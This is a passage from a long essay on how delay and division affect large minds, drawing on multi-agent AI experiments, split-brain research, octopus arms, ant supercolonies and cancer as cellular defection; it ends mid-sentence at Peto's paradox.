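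Epoch AI expects developers to replace such rules with training. Models would learn through large-scale trial and error how many agents to start, how to divide a task and how to deal with conflicts. Epoch AI compares the rules to the earlier trick of telling models to think step by step, which became unnecessary as training improved.

This is a forecast, and Epoch AI does not measure how much training would save. Much of the gain it cites from existing teams comes from extra computing. Claude Research did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test, but it processed 3.75 times as much text.

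Training seems most likely to remove avoidable overhead. Trained agents might stop looking up things they can already see, and might agree sooner on who edits which file. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce overhead further by exchanging their internal numerical states instead of text. But some steps would still have to wait for the results of others, so Amdahl's limit would still apply, as would light delay in a planet-sized system.

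### Structure that agents form unasked

There is less evidence about how agents organise themselves without instructions, and some of it comes from the reasoning of a single model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that when models were rewarded only for correct answers, their reasoning became more like a conversation. Models first trained on conversations also improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

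These measurements are weak evidence about sub-agents because they come from a conversation within one chain of thought. All the voices appear in the same text, so they share a state, and none of them acts without the others. The result still gives some support to Paul Hughes's argument on the Extropians list that a variety of viewpoints is useful in itself. A mind might therefore have a reason to divide up its thinking even if it faced no delays.

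Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom took part in this research, draw a much broader conclusion from it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that the usual picture of a future superintelligence as one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong, and that intelligence will grow the way a society does. An agent facing a hard problem would copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine their results. Any copy could do the same, and the society would shrink again once it had solved the problem.

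In this picture, a mind breaks up and reunites many times. Evans and colleagues offer no measurements of how well this would work, and the crafting test suggests it would sometimes do harm. They also argue, again by analogy with human history, that large societies of agents will need institutions, much as a court depends more on the roles of judge and jury than on who fills them.

The most detailed experiment on self-organisation used a market. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a population of agents the same underlying model but different instructions, and most of them could do only part of a task. At each step, every agent looks at the current state of the task and, if it decides it has something to contribute, enters an auction with a fixed bid. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward the task provides.

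Suppose a planner wins the first auction with a bid of 2, which goes to the organisers. A second agent then wins with a bid of 3, which goes to the planner, and earns 10 for solving the problem. The planner profits by 1 and the second agent by 7. If the second agent fails, it loses 3, and after enough failures it goes bankrupt. The system then replaces it with a new agent that has revised instructions. The system also copies the richest agents with variations, and charges every agent rent so that idle ones eventually disappear.

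Auctions determine the order in which the agents work and which of them survive, without instructions from anyone. But Qi and colleagues designed the auctions, set the rent and the rewards, and gave the agents their starting roles, so the agents organised themselves only within those rules.

On a mathematics test, the market raised a small model's success rate from 15.9 percent to an average of 43.9 percent, and to 57.0 percent in the best run. The average was below the 51.9 percent that the same model scored as a single agent that could tackle whole problems without restrictions. On financial research, the market reached 60 percent, compared with 45 percent for a single agent.

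Such a market needs no central planner, but it would be slow over long distances. The agents all need to see the current state of the task, and the auction has to collect their bids before any of them can act. A market spread across a planet would have to wait for distant agents at every step, much as Spanner waits for votes.

Other experiments with markets have had mixed results. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes one in which agents built on a single model were finding suitable suppliers for news queries 73.4 percent of the time by the end. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that when AI agents trade with one another, prices settle less reliably at the level where supply matches demand than when people trade. Robin Hanson's observation that economies work without central control or common goals may therefore hold less well for markets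 of these agents.

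## Large brains, divided brains and the octopus

Animals have had to coordinate distant parts of their bodies for hundreds of millions of years, whereas teams of AI agents are only a few years old. Nerve signals are so much slower than light that delay can matter even within one brain. If delay makes a system less unified, large brains should be less unified than small ones.

### Slow links between the hemispheres

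A mammal's brain has two hemispheres, each of which mainly senses and moves the opposite side of the body. In most mammals, including humans, a thick bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum connects them. Thin fibres carry signals slowly, and most fibres in the human callosum are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Ringo and colleagues (1994) estimated in *Time is of the essence* that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way along an average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the human brain.

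A single crossing would cause little delay, but some computations may need the two hemispheres to exchange signals repeatedly until they reach a stable result. Ten crossings would take at least a quarter of a second. The callosum also contains thicker, faster fibres, but too few to carry detailed information. Ringo and colleagues conjectured that brains avoid the delay by keeping all the circuits for a fast, detailed task in one hemisphere. Tasks that use overlapping circuits would then be on the same side, so the hemispheres would specialise. They predicted that elephants and whales, which have large brains, would also have highly specialised hemispheres.

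Sandberg got a delay ratio of S = 1 for the human brain by assuming that signals travel at 100 metres per second. With the same one-millisecond step but the 25-millisecond delay of an average callosal fibre, S is at least 25. A brain can evidently hold together when S is well above 1, though 25 is far below the 67 million of a fast planet-sized machine.

Later measurements support the delay estimates. Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, used an electron microscope to measure fibres from 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. In every species, most fibres were less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Estimated crossing times ranged from 11 to 38 milliseconds for a fibre of median thickness, and from 3 to 9 milliseconds for one thicker than 95 percent of the others.

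Larger brains had moderately longer delays. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalysed a corrected version of these figures. The heaviest brain weighed 148 times as much as the lightest, but median crossing times differed by a factor of only 3.4. If fibres had grown longer in proportion to brain width but no faster, the factor would have been about 5.3. Thicker fibres therefore make up for part of the extra distance.

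Brains cannot thicken all their fibres, because a fibre twice as thick carries signals about twice as fast but takes up four times the cross-section. Sandberg found the same wiring problem in Zeus. Brains seem to have evolved a small number of fast fibres among many slow ones. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that larger brains had more thick, insulated fibres, the fastest of which could carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most callosal fibres are about equally thin in different species, that only a few get much thicker as brains grow, and that the slow fibres may have their own uses.

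A planet-sized machine could not copy this solution. Its signals would already travel at close to the speed of light, so it could add more links but not faster ones.

Large brains also have relatively fewer links between the hemispheres. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* cites a comparison of seven mammals, from rats to horses, in which the proportion of callosal fibres fell as brain mass rose. Humans have the smallest corpus callosum relative to brain size among the 11 primate species in CARTA's *Corpus Callosum Size*.

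### Does delay make the hemispheres specialise?

It is harder to show that delay causes specialisation. *The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity* found that human brain regions that do different jobs on the two sides tend to have weaker connections through the corpus callosum. This fits the conjecture, and counts against the rival idea that the hemispheres specialise by suppressing each other through the callosum, which would require strong connections. But the weak connections could result from specialisation, since brains prune links they rarely use.

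The best direct test was *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023), which compared paw or hand preference, a sign of differences between the hemispheres, across 28 species. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data. If Ringo and colleagues were right, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals without a preference, and more left-handed and more right-handed ones.

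Only the last of these predictions held. About 30 percent of animals had no preference, and brain size made no significant difference to this share. Larger-brained species had more right-handed individuals but fewer left-handed ones. Using the number of neurons instead of brain mass gave the same result. Delay does not explain why animals would favour one particular side, so something else must be involved. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social animals may benefit from having the same preference as their companions.

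This counts against the conjecture, but not decisively. Paw preference is only one kind of specialisation, and the sample contained no elephants or whales, the animals that Ringo and colleagues singled out. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that nobody has yet comprehensively compared specialisation across primates. It is well established that crossing times grow with brain size, and plausible that they drive specialisation, but the evidence for the second claim is mixed.

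Even if the conjecture is right, it describes only a division of labour. The hemispheres would share fewer details of their work, but this would not give them different goals, and each would depend on the other for the jobs it had given up. *The architecture of functional lateralisation* points out that a brain with less communication between its halves may recover less well from an injury.

### Sleeping with one hemisphere at a time

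Whales and dolphins can sleep with one hemisphere while the other stays awake. During this sleep, they keep swimming and come up to breathe. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons fire and fall silent together, producing slow electrical waves. Land mammals usually have these waves in both hemispheres at once, but whales and dolphins have them in only one for 70 to 90 percent of their sleep, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *The Sentinel Sleep Theory* describes one-sided sleep as their only form of sleep.

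Fur seals, sea lions and several birds also sleep with one hemisphere at a time. *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* reports that the eye opposite the sleeping hemisphere is usually closed and the other open. *Eye state asymmetry during aquatic unihemispheric slow wave sleep* (Kendall-Bar, Vyssotski and colleagues, 2019) gives one proposed explanation, that this lets the animal watch for predators and for others of its own kind.

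Signal delay probably has little to do with why some animals sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Birds do it too, although their brains are much smaller than dolphins' and signals have less distance to cover. Fur seals sleep this way mainly in the water and sleep with both hemispheres on land, although the distance between the hemispheres is the same in both places. A weak connection between the hemispheres may still be necessary. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* points out that birds have no callosum and that whales and dolphins have a small one, which may stop slow waves from spreading between hemispheres. However, cutting the callosum in humans does not by itself produce one-sided sleep.

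Some researchers doubt that half of a dolphin's brain is really asleep, since the animal keeps moving and nobody has clearly shown that the hemisphere with slow waves responds less. *Is Sleep Essential?* argues in reply that metabolism falls on that side of the brain, and that a few brief reports describe dolphins responding little or not at all while swimming in circles in this state. The paper calls it at least plausible that one half is unresponsive while the other is awake.

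If so, a dolphin's hemispheres lose much of their shared state every day, yet they show no sign of conflict afterwards. But this is an easy case, because a sleeping hemisphere does not act on plans of its own. People with a severed corpus callosum are a harder case, since both hemispheres are awake.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his colleagues began testing such patients at the California Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry* (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024) credits this work with providing the first scientific evidence about how the human hemispheres differ and communicate. Sperry shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1981.

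In a typical experiment, the patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen while a word appears on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move. A word on the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, so the patient can read it out. A word on the left goes to the right hemisphere. The patient usually denies having seen anything, but can pick out the matching object by touch with the left hand, which is hidden from view. If "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right, the patient says "ring" but picks out a key with the left hand.

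In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga, who had worked with Sperry, and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a young patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He seems to have made up this reason, because his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not been shown the snow.

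The hemispheres of split-brain patients share much less information than they did before the operation, yet most of these patients behave like anyone else in daily life. Their hands sometimes conflict, mostly soon after the operation. The two hemispheres still have the same body, much the same past and some deeper connections between them, and the patient can show both of them an object just by looking around.

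Simple reactions show that a full cut slows signals between the hemispheres but does not stop them. *Detecting functional magnetic resonance imaging activation in white matter* reports that people pressing a button when a light flashes take about 2 to 8 milliseconds longer if the light and the hand are on opposite sides. It gives reaction times 4 to 14 times as long for split-brain patients, which presumably refers to the extra time for crossing, since ordinary reactions already take a few hundred milliseconds.

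### One mind or two?

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reopened the question of what split-brain surgery divides. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could report whether a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and roughly where, about equally well in words, with the left hand or with the right. But they could not reliably tell whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had split perception but left consciousness whole.

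Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others disagreed. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side and can pick up cues from what the other does, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. These explanations fit the pattern of successes and failures fairly well. A crude cue may be enough to convey whether and roughly where something appeared, but comparing two shapes takes more information.

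The dispute is hard to settle because both sides rely on the patients' behaviour. A person with one consciousness and two streams of perception might give the same answers as two cooperating consciousnesses in one body. In a 2020 joint review, Pinto, Volz and others left the question open and called for more detailed tests. Researchers disagree much less about how the patients act, which is mostly as one person.

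### How much of the connection is needed

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a small part of the callosum can do the work of the whole. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), published in PNAS, used brain scans of a new group of patients with full or partial cuts to measure how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. The researchers had expected each remaining part of the callosum to support only the regions it connects. Volz, who took part in this work, explains in a conference abstract that a full cut severely disrupted the networks that span both hemispheres, but these networks survived even when surgeons had left less than a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum.

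Behaviour agrees with the scans in at least one case. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) describes a patient, BT, who did as well as people with an intact callosum on bedside tests that normally reveal a split. A scan and the surgeon's report then showed that part of his splenium remained. Older evidence is consistent with this. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* notes that cuts to the rear of the callosum produced the classic symptoms, while cuts confined to the front had effects that only special tests could detect.

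*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a university news article, overstates the PNAS result by presenting it as evidence that even minimal connections can unify consciousness. The scans do not measure experience, and because they track blood flow over several seconds, they cannot show how well the hemispheres coordinate millisecond by millisecond. Few people have had these operations, and their brains may have adapted in unusual ways.

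A centimetre of callosum is also a substantial link. The whole callosum has about 250 million fibres and is roughly 8 centimetres long, so a centimetre would contain some 30 million if they were evenly spread. Even at one bit per second each, they could carry 30 megabits per second. That is a rough guess, but engineers could easily provide that much bandwidth between two satellites.

Surgeons who cut most of the corpus callosum reduce the number of fibres, but the remaining ones carry signals as quickly as before. The patients therefore show that a mind can manage with far less bandwidth than normal, but they provide little evidence about whether it could manage with much longer delays.

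### The octopus

An octopus's nervous system is much more divided. Roughly two-thirds of its about 500 million neurons are in the eight arms. Each arm has a thick nerve cord down the middle, with clusters of neurons that control the nearby muscles and suckers. Comparatively few fibres connect these cords to the brain.

In 2001, German Sumbre and colleagues showed that an octopus arm can make a reaching movement without the brain. They cut the connections between an arm and the brain, then touched the arm's skin or passed a current through its nerve cord. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in a normal reach, with a bend that starts near the base and travels towards the tip. The brain can therefore start a reach and set its direction, and leave control of the individual muscles to the arm's own circuits.

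The brain has more influence over the arms than this might suggest. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether the brain can guide a single arm, using a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. The arm had to pass through a tube and choose one of three compartments, with a visual mark showing which one held food. The route took the arm out of the water, so it could not follow the taste of the food. Most of the octopuses learned to steer the arm to the marked compartment. The eyes send their signals to the brain, not to the arms, so the brain must have combined what the animal saw with some information about where its arm was. In a later study, Gutnick and colleagues found that octopuses could also learn to choose the correct branch of an opaque maze by what the arm felt, which shows that useful information also travels from the arm to the brain.

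The division continues within each octopus arm. Cassady Olson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the arm's main nerve cord consists of segments, with gaps between them through which nerves leave for the muscles. The nerves to each sucker come from several segments and form a map of the sucker. In squid, they found these segments where the limbs have suckers, but not along the sucker-free stalks of the tentacles. This suggests that segmentation helps to control suckers, though anatomy alone cannot show how much control each segment has.

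The arms also need to stay out of each other's way. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that severed arms, which can keep moving and grasping for about an hour, would not attach their suckers to octopus skin. They readily grabbed other objects, including skinned pieces of octopus arm. Some chemical in the skin seems to prevent the suckers from gripping. An octopus can therefore keep its arms from tangling without its brain constantly tracking all eight. Live octopuses did sometimes grab a severed arm, so the brain can apparently override the reflex.

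An octopus's brain and arms thus share little detailed information, because the brain does not receive everything that the arms feel and do. The brain sets the aims, as the maze shows, but leaves much of the execution to the arms. This is a small example of the layers that Sandberg proposed for very large minds. The arms have common goals only in a loose sense, since nobody knows whether an arm wants anything. But they evolved to serve a single body and do not reproduce by themselves, which removes most of the evolutionary pressure to work against it. Sharing a body does not always prevent conflict, since individual cells can multiply at the body's expense and cause cancer.

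Delay may partly explain this design. Octopus nerves lack the insulation that speeds up signals in mammals. If signals in an arm travel at a few metres per second, a message from the tip of a half-metre arm takes a tenth of a second or more to reach the brain. But a soft arm can bend at almost any point and in any direction, so controlling it from the brain would take a lot of computation even if signals were instantaneous. The octopus is therefore good evidence that a body with many semi-independent parts can act as one animal, but weaker evidence that delay produces such parts.

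### Bennett's limit on the size of a conscious moment

None of this shows whether an octopus, or a planet-sized machine, would have a single experience. In the preprint that reanalysed the callosal data, Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that there is a limit to how big a conscious mind can be. He starts from the common idea that a conscious moment takes up a short window of time, in which the brain combines "ingredients" such as a sight, a sound and a feeling. He uses "ingredient" to mean a physical fact, such as a particular pattern of firing neurons.

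Bennett makes two assumptions, which he jointly calls Chord:

- At some instant within the window, all the ingredients are present together.
- Within the same window, the places that hold the ingredients exchange signals in both directions.

He calls the weaker alternative Arpeggio, which requires only that each ingredient be present at some point in the window. The names come from music, where the notes of a chord sound together and those of an arpeggio follow one another. Three lamps that flash in turn within a second satisfy Arpeggio but not Chord's first requirement, because they are never all lit at once.

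If Chord is right, the width of a conscious system has a limit:

D ≤ κ*v*θ

Here D is the greatest distance between two places that contribute to the moment, *v* is the speed of the signals and θ (theta) is the length of the window. The factor κ (kappa) depends on which places have to exchange signals. If two places must exchange a message and a reply within θ, they can be at most *v*θ/2 apart. If every place must do this with every other, κ is ½. If each place only has to do it with a central hub, each can be *v*θ/2 from the hub, so two on opposite sides can be *v*θ apart and κ is 1.

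Bennett uses a signal speed of 10 metres per second and a window of 50 milliseconds for the human brain. With a hub, this gives a maximum width of half a metre, and the brain is well within that at 15 centimetres. The table applies the same window to a machine whose signals travel at the speed of light, and shortens the window in proportion for faster minds.

| System | Window | Greatest width with a hub | Greatest width if all parts exchange signals directly |
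|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 50 milliseconds | 0.5 metres | 0.25 metres |
| Machine at human speed | 50 milliseconds | 15,000 kilometres | 7,500 kilometres |
| Machine a thousand times faster | 50 microseconds | 15 kilometres | 7.5 kilometres |
| Machine a million times faster | 50 nanoseconds | 15 metres | 7.5 metres |

A conscious moment could therefore span the Earth at human speed, but only with a hub. Zeus would be slightly too wide for one. The first figure for the machine at human speed is half of Sandberg's estimate because Bennett's window is half as long.

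A longer window would permit a larger mind, but Bennett argues that nobody can stretch it at will. The ingredients of a moment have to last long enough to belong to it together, and he estimates that a state of the human cortex lasts only 10 to 100 milliseconds. With a hub, a moment that spanned Uranos would need a window of about 17 minutes, so its ingredients would have to be slow, stable states. Engineers might be able to build such a mind, but its experiences would be very slow and might be quite unlike ours.

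### What the limit depends on

Bennett says the limit holds only if Chord does. Under Arpeggio, distance imposes no limit, because the parts of a moment need not influence one another. A swarm light-years across could qualify, given a long enough window. Bennett says a river, a galaxy or an old rock might also qualify, and regards this as a reason to reject Arpeggio.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because Bennett's wider theory also requires a conscious system to distinguish its own actions from other events, which rivers and rocks do not do. Someone could therefore accept both Arpeggio and that requirement and still deny that rocks are conscious.

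Bennett also cites evidence from brains. When people notice a briefly shown image, distant areas of the brain synchronise for a moment. They synchronise less when the image goes unnoticed, even if local activity is similar. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong local response, but the response does not spread as it does in waking people. Bennett calls this support tentative. The evidence suggests that consciousness goes with communication between distant areas, which favours the second half of Chord. It bears less on the first half, since areas can work together closely without all their ingredients being present at a single instant.

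Bennett writes that the size limit follows from both halves together, but his theorem uses only the exchange of signals, so someone who rejected the idea of a single instant could keep the limit. The single instant matters for his conclusion about AI models in data centres. Their chips exchange signals fast enough but compute in stages, so the ingredients of a thought may never all be present at once. Under Chord, such a system would then have no unified moment, however small it was.

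The limit is looser than it first appears, because κ grows with the number of links between the most distant parts. If a thousand places form a chain and each exchanges signals only with its neighbours, κ is about 500, and a mind at human speed could be 7.5 million kilometres long. Its two ends could not affect each other within the window, so they probably would not share an experience in any interesting sense. But the formula allows a mind this long, and ruling it out would take a further argument about how many links are too many.

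Bennett's computer simulation adds little support. He gave messages small random delays and found that unity breaks down close to the predicted sizes. But he counted a moment as unified only if all the required exchanges finished in time, so the simulation shows that random delays do not shift the threshold much. It cannot show that the threshold has anything to do with consciousness. A better test would be to find a reliable marker of unified experience and look for cases where it appeared even though the exchanges could not have finished in time.

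A system that could not have a unified experience could still act as a unit. Bennett's examples include a group of people in conversation, who under Chord are too slow to share a conscious moment but can still work together. He describes what lies beyond the limit as "a bigger committee". A committee can keep minutes, follow a chair and pursue one outcome. A swarm around a star could likewise carry out a single plan for thousands of years without having any experience as a whole.

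## Ant supercolonies and cancer

Ant nests and cells can reproduce, unlike octopus arms, so a selfish variety of either could spread at the expense of the rest. Yet some ant colonies have stayed at peace across thousands of kilometres, and large animals keep trillions of cells cooperating for decades.

### A colony 6,000 kilometres long

The Argentine ant is native to South America, and people have accidentally carried it to every other continent with a Mediterranean climate. Most ants attack members of other colonies, even those of their own species, but Argentine ants form supercolonies, in which workers and queens move freely between nests. *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) defines a supercolony as a colony with no internal fighting and so many nests that ants in distant ones cannot cooperate directly.

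Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, tested how far this peace extends in Europe. They collected about 5,000 workers from one nest at each of 33 sites along 6,004 kilometres of coast. They then put one worker from each of two sites together in a small vial for ten minutes. Without knowing which sites the ants came from, they scored the ants' behaviour on a scale from ignoring each other to prolonged fighting.

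In 98 percent of the 1,151 trials, the ants either fought vigorously or showed no hostility. Three sites in eastern Spain belonged to one supercolony, and all the other sites, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain, belonged to a second. Ants from the same supercolony never fought. Of 241 meetings between ants from different supercolonies, 235 ended in a death.

Ants inspect each other by tapping with their antennae, and they usually spend longer on strangers. These ants tapped members of their own supercolony about nine times in ten minutes, whether the other ant came from the same nest or a distant site. Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other after 18 months in the laboratory, when every worker had hatched there and lived in the same conditions, so the difference between the supercolonies must be largely inherited. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular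 Hydrocarbon Profiles* (2022) supports this with a field experiment in which rival supercolonies ate the same food and kept fighting.

In *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony* (2010), van Wilgenburg, Torres and Tsutsui extended the test to other continents. They put two workers in a dish for three minutes and counted the trial as aggressive if a marked ant bit, grabbed, recoiled or opened its jaws in threat. The table shows the results for ants from the main Californian supercolony when paired with others.

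| Ants tested against the main Californian supercolony | Aggressive trials |
|---|---|
| Europe, main supercolony | 0 of 50 |
| Japan | 0 of 50 |
| New Zealand | 0 of 50 |
| Hawaii, larger supercolony | 0 of 20 |
| Australia | 4 of 50 |
| South Africa | 20 of 50 |
| Hawaii, smaller supercolony | 31 of 40 |
| California, a smaller supercolony | 42 of 50 |

A three-minute test in a dish can show that ants tolerate each other, but not that they would raise each other's young. Chemical evidence supports the test results, though. Ants recognise colony members by waxy compounds on their bodies, and the populations that accepted each other had very similar mixtures of these compounds. The more the mixtures differed, the more often the ants fought. The populations that accepted each other were also genetically similar. According to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy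 ant Nylanderia fulva* (2018), those in Europe, Japan and California probably all descend from a single introduction from Argentina.

Many of these populations have been apart for more than a century, yet they have changed surprisingly little. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues suggest that shipping may keep them alike by occasionally carrying ants between them. New Zealand's border officials intercepted Argentine ants 37 times in 21 years, and others presumably got through. Residents attack newcomers that smell different, so only similar ones would survive to breed, which would keep the scent uniform around the world.

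### Peace without coordination

*Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) gives the extent of the Argentine ant supercolony as 1,000 kilometres in California, 2,800 in Australia and 6,000 in Europe. However, the European supercolony has large gaps with no Argentine ants, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a New Zealand service for journalists. The expert adds that ants from Auckland and Wellington would never normally meet unless people moved them.

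The ants share no state over such distances, because an ant in Italy learns nothing of what happens in Portugal. They have no central control either, even within a nest. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who wrote that an ant colony has no overseer and that no worker carries a plan of the colony in its brain. *Supercolonies of ants* (Helanterä, 2022), a review of the research, finds no clear organisation above local groups of nests.

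The ants have common goals only in a weak sense. Each works for the brood near it, and the supercolony has no joint project. A very large mind could easily copy the ants' method by giving all its parts a signal that distant parts would recognise immediately. This might stop them from fighting, but it would not get them to build anything together. A signal of shared origin is also a poor guide to how a part will behave. An ant with the right wax could stop working, and the others would still let it in.

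### Why biologists expect supercolonies to decay

Worker ants rarely or never reproduce, so their genes spread only through the relatives they help. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when evolution favours such help:

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Relatedness is 1 for an identical twin and 0 for a random member of the population. In an ant colony whose only queen mated once, sisters have a relatedness of 0.75, so help between them can easily satisfy the formula. A supercolony has many queens, and its ants mix between nests. Pedersen and colleagues could not distinguish the relatedness of nestmates from zero. If it is zero, the left side of the formula is also zero, however large the benefit, and natural selection no longer favours helping by workers.

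One danger is that selfish varieties will spread. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* (2009) explains that if workers help unrelated ants, selection should favour females that become queens or produce males instead of working. A team led by Daniel Kronauer has found a strain of this kind in another species, a clonal ant, though not in a supercolony. Individuals of this strain that would normally become workers develop traits of queens, and they depend on workers in ordinary colonies to survive.

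Workers could also get worse at their jobs without any selfish variety taking over. In *Unicolonial ants* (2009), Heikki Helanterä and colleagues argue that once help goes to random members of the population, selection stops weeding out mutations that make workers less useful. They call supercolonial ants an evolutionary dead end, successful in the short term but unlikely to last. Their evidence is that supercolonial species are scattered around the ant family tree. *Societies Drifting Apart?* (2010) adds that none of these species has a closest relative that also forms supercolonies. We would expect this pattern if supercolonial lineages died out before they could branch, but also if they often went back to ordinary colonies.

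The argument is weaker for ants that stay near their birthplace, because their neighbours are more likely to be relatives. *Do unicolonial wood ants favor kin?* (Helanterä, 2009) describes a wood-ant supercolony containing several extended families, which lived together peacefully although they seemed to recognise each other as unrelated. In the yellow crazy ant, studied in *Societies Drifting Apart?*, workers in a supercolony are closely related, so selfish behaviour is less likely to evolve.

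Competition between supercolonies may also limit selfishness. Pedersen and colleagues found that Argentine ants form supercolonies in their native range too, but these are only 25 to 500 metres across. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel and Pedersen, 2009) compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and estimated that new supercolonies replace about a third of the old ones every year. A supercolony full of selfish ants would presumably be among those replaced. In most of Europe, the main supercolony has no rival of its own species to replace it. A machine intelligence that filled a planet or an orbit would lack this safeguard too, because no outside rival would displace its selfish regions.

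### What has happened to supercolonies since

The predicted decay has not shown up in the Argentine ant's behaviour, although some of its invasions are more than a century old. Helanterä still called the persistence of supercolonies enigmatic in 2022. In *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies* (2022), an interview by Roberta Gibson and Patrick Krapf, he said that biologists needed to follow supercolonies through their whole lifespans and to include those that fail, not only the biggest and most amazing. The genetics are also unclear. Lagunas-Robles, Alam and Brelsford (2025), in *Unexpected absence of a multiple-queen supergene haplotype from supercolonial populations*, found that wood ants can form supercolonies without a stretch of DNA that usually goes with many-queen colonies.

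Some supercolonies have collapsed, but apparently for other reasons. Argentine ant populations in New Zealand lasted an average of 14.1 years, according to Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* reports that the researchers did not know the cause but suspected a disease, to which such genetically similar ants would be especially vulnerable. A single-celled parasite did destroy populations of another invader, the tawny crazy ant, and researchers then used it to wipe out two more, according to *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect* (2022). The genetic similarity that keeps these ants at peace may therefore also allow one parasite to kill them all, and a mind made of identical copies might share this weakness.

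### Policing among bees and wasps

Honeybees deal more directly with selfish members, by destroying their eggs. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's, so she would gain by laying. But a queen mates with a dozen or more males, which makes most workers half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages little more than 0.125. Each worker therefore does best if the others' eggs die. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that workers remove eggs laid by other workers and spare many more of the queen's. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. Policing can thus remove the advantage of selfishness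 even where kinship is too weak to prevent it, partly because eggs, like Bitcoin's blocks, are easy to check.

### Cancer as defection

A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, nearly all with the same genes. A cancer is a line of cells that has stopped working for the body and multiplies at its expense. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis et al., 2015) describes it as a breakdown of cooperation. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when the body needs them to, specialise, share resources and look after their surroundings, and cancers break all of these rules. Cancer cells also mutate as they divide, and those that grow fastest or survive treatment leave the most descendants, so a tumour evolves within the patient's lifetime.

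Most cancers die with the body, but a few spread from one animal to another. One that dogs pass on when they mate comes from the cells of a single animal that lived thousands of years ago. Another has spread between Tasmanian devils through bites since at least 1996.

Bodies have several defences against cancer:

- **A single-cell start.** Every body begins as one fertilised egg, so its cells start out with the same genes and any selfish variety has to arise afresh. Ant supercolonies lack this protection, because groups of queens and workers found new nests together and can take a selfish variety with them.
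- **Limits on division.** The ends of a cell's chromosomes shorten each time it divides, and most human cells stop after about 50 divisions. About nine in ten cancers get round this by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the ends.
- **Cell suicide.** The protein p53 responds to damaged DNA by stopping a cell from dividing or making it kill itself. About half of human cancers have mutations in TP53, the gene for this protein.
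- **Immune policing.** Immune cells patrol the body and kill cells that look abnormal. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant get cancer about twice as often as other people, partly because they are more vulnerable to viruses that cause it.

These defences can all work without instructions from the brain. A damaged cell kills itself in response to conditions inside it, and an immune cell responds to what it meets. A very large mind could police its parts in the same way, without waiting for messages to cross it, if each part or its neighbours could recognise the damage.

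### Peto's paradox

If every cell has some chance of turning cancerous, animals with more cells should get more cancer. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live at least 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This puzzle, called Peto's paradox, is a good test of whether larger groups are harder to keep together.

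Suppose that all cells run the same independent risk. If a small animal has a chance *q* of getting cancer in its lifetime, an animal with *n* times as many cells and the same lifespan has this chance:

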